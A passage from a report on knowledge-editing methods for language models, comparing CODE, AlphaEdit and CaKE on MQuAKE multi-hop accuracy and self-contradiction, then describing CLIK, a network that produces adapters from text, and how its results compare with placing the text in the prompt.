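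The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on two-step MQuAKE questions. The last column is the share of cases in which the model contradicted itself, either on a direct question about the edit or on a harder one that offered both the old and the new answer.

| Method | Multi-hop accuracy (%) | Self-contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| CODE without the explanation | 62.0 | 54.4 |
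| CODE | 75.3 | 5.8 |
| CaKE, with extra multi-hop training data | 87.8 | 28.6 |
| CODE, with extra multi-hop training data | 77.3 | 2.2 |

CaKE, a rival method that changes the weights, was more accurate but led to self-contradiction much more often. It also damaged other abilities. After 90 edits, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72% to 39%, while CODE left it almost unchanged. Training with CODE took about nine and a half minutes for a single fact on one graphics card, but 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90.

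### Replacing the training run with one computation

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built MQuAKE) avoids a new training run for each fact. Its system, CLIK, includes a second network that reads a text and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the language model. After the researchers train this network once, by distillation on many texts, it produces an adapter for a new text in less than half a second.

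The tests of CLIK used Qwen3-4B, with made-up details the model could know only from the text and passages that contradicted well-known facts. The figures are the percentage of answers that followed the text.

| Where the information is | One altered detail in a passage | Facts about invented things | Contradiction of a well-known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| In the adapter | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
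| In the prompt | 93.8 | 91.4 | 84.7 |

The adapter produces most of the effect of putting the text in the prompt, but scores 21 to 29 points lower, with the largest gap when the text contradicts stored knowledge. In those cases, the model gave its old answer 32% of the time with the adapter, compared with 12% with the text in the prompt. On six sets of reading questions, the average score was 30.0 with the adapter and 50.4 with the text in the prompt. Some of that gap may come from an instruction about answer format that was not part of CLIK's training.

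An adapter saves memory only if the text it replaces is long enough. One adapter takes up as much memory as the model's stored working data for 288 tokens of prompt, so it is smaller than the data for a long document but many times larger than the data for a one-sentence prefix.
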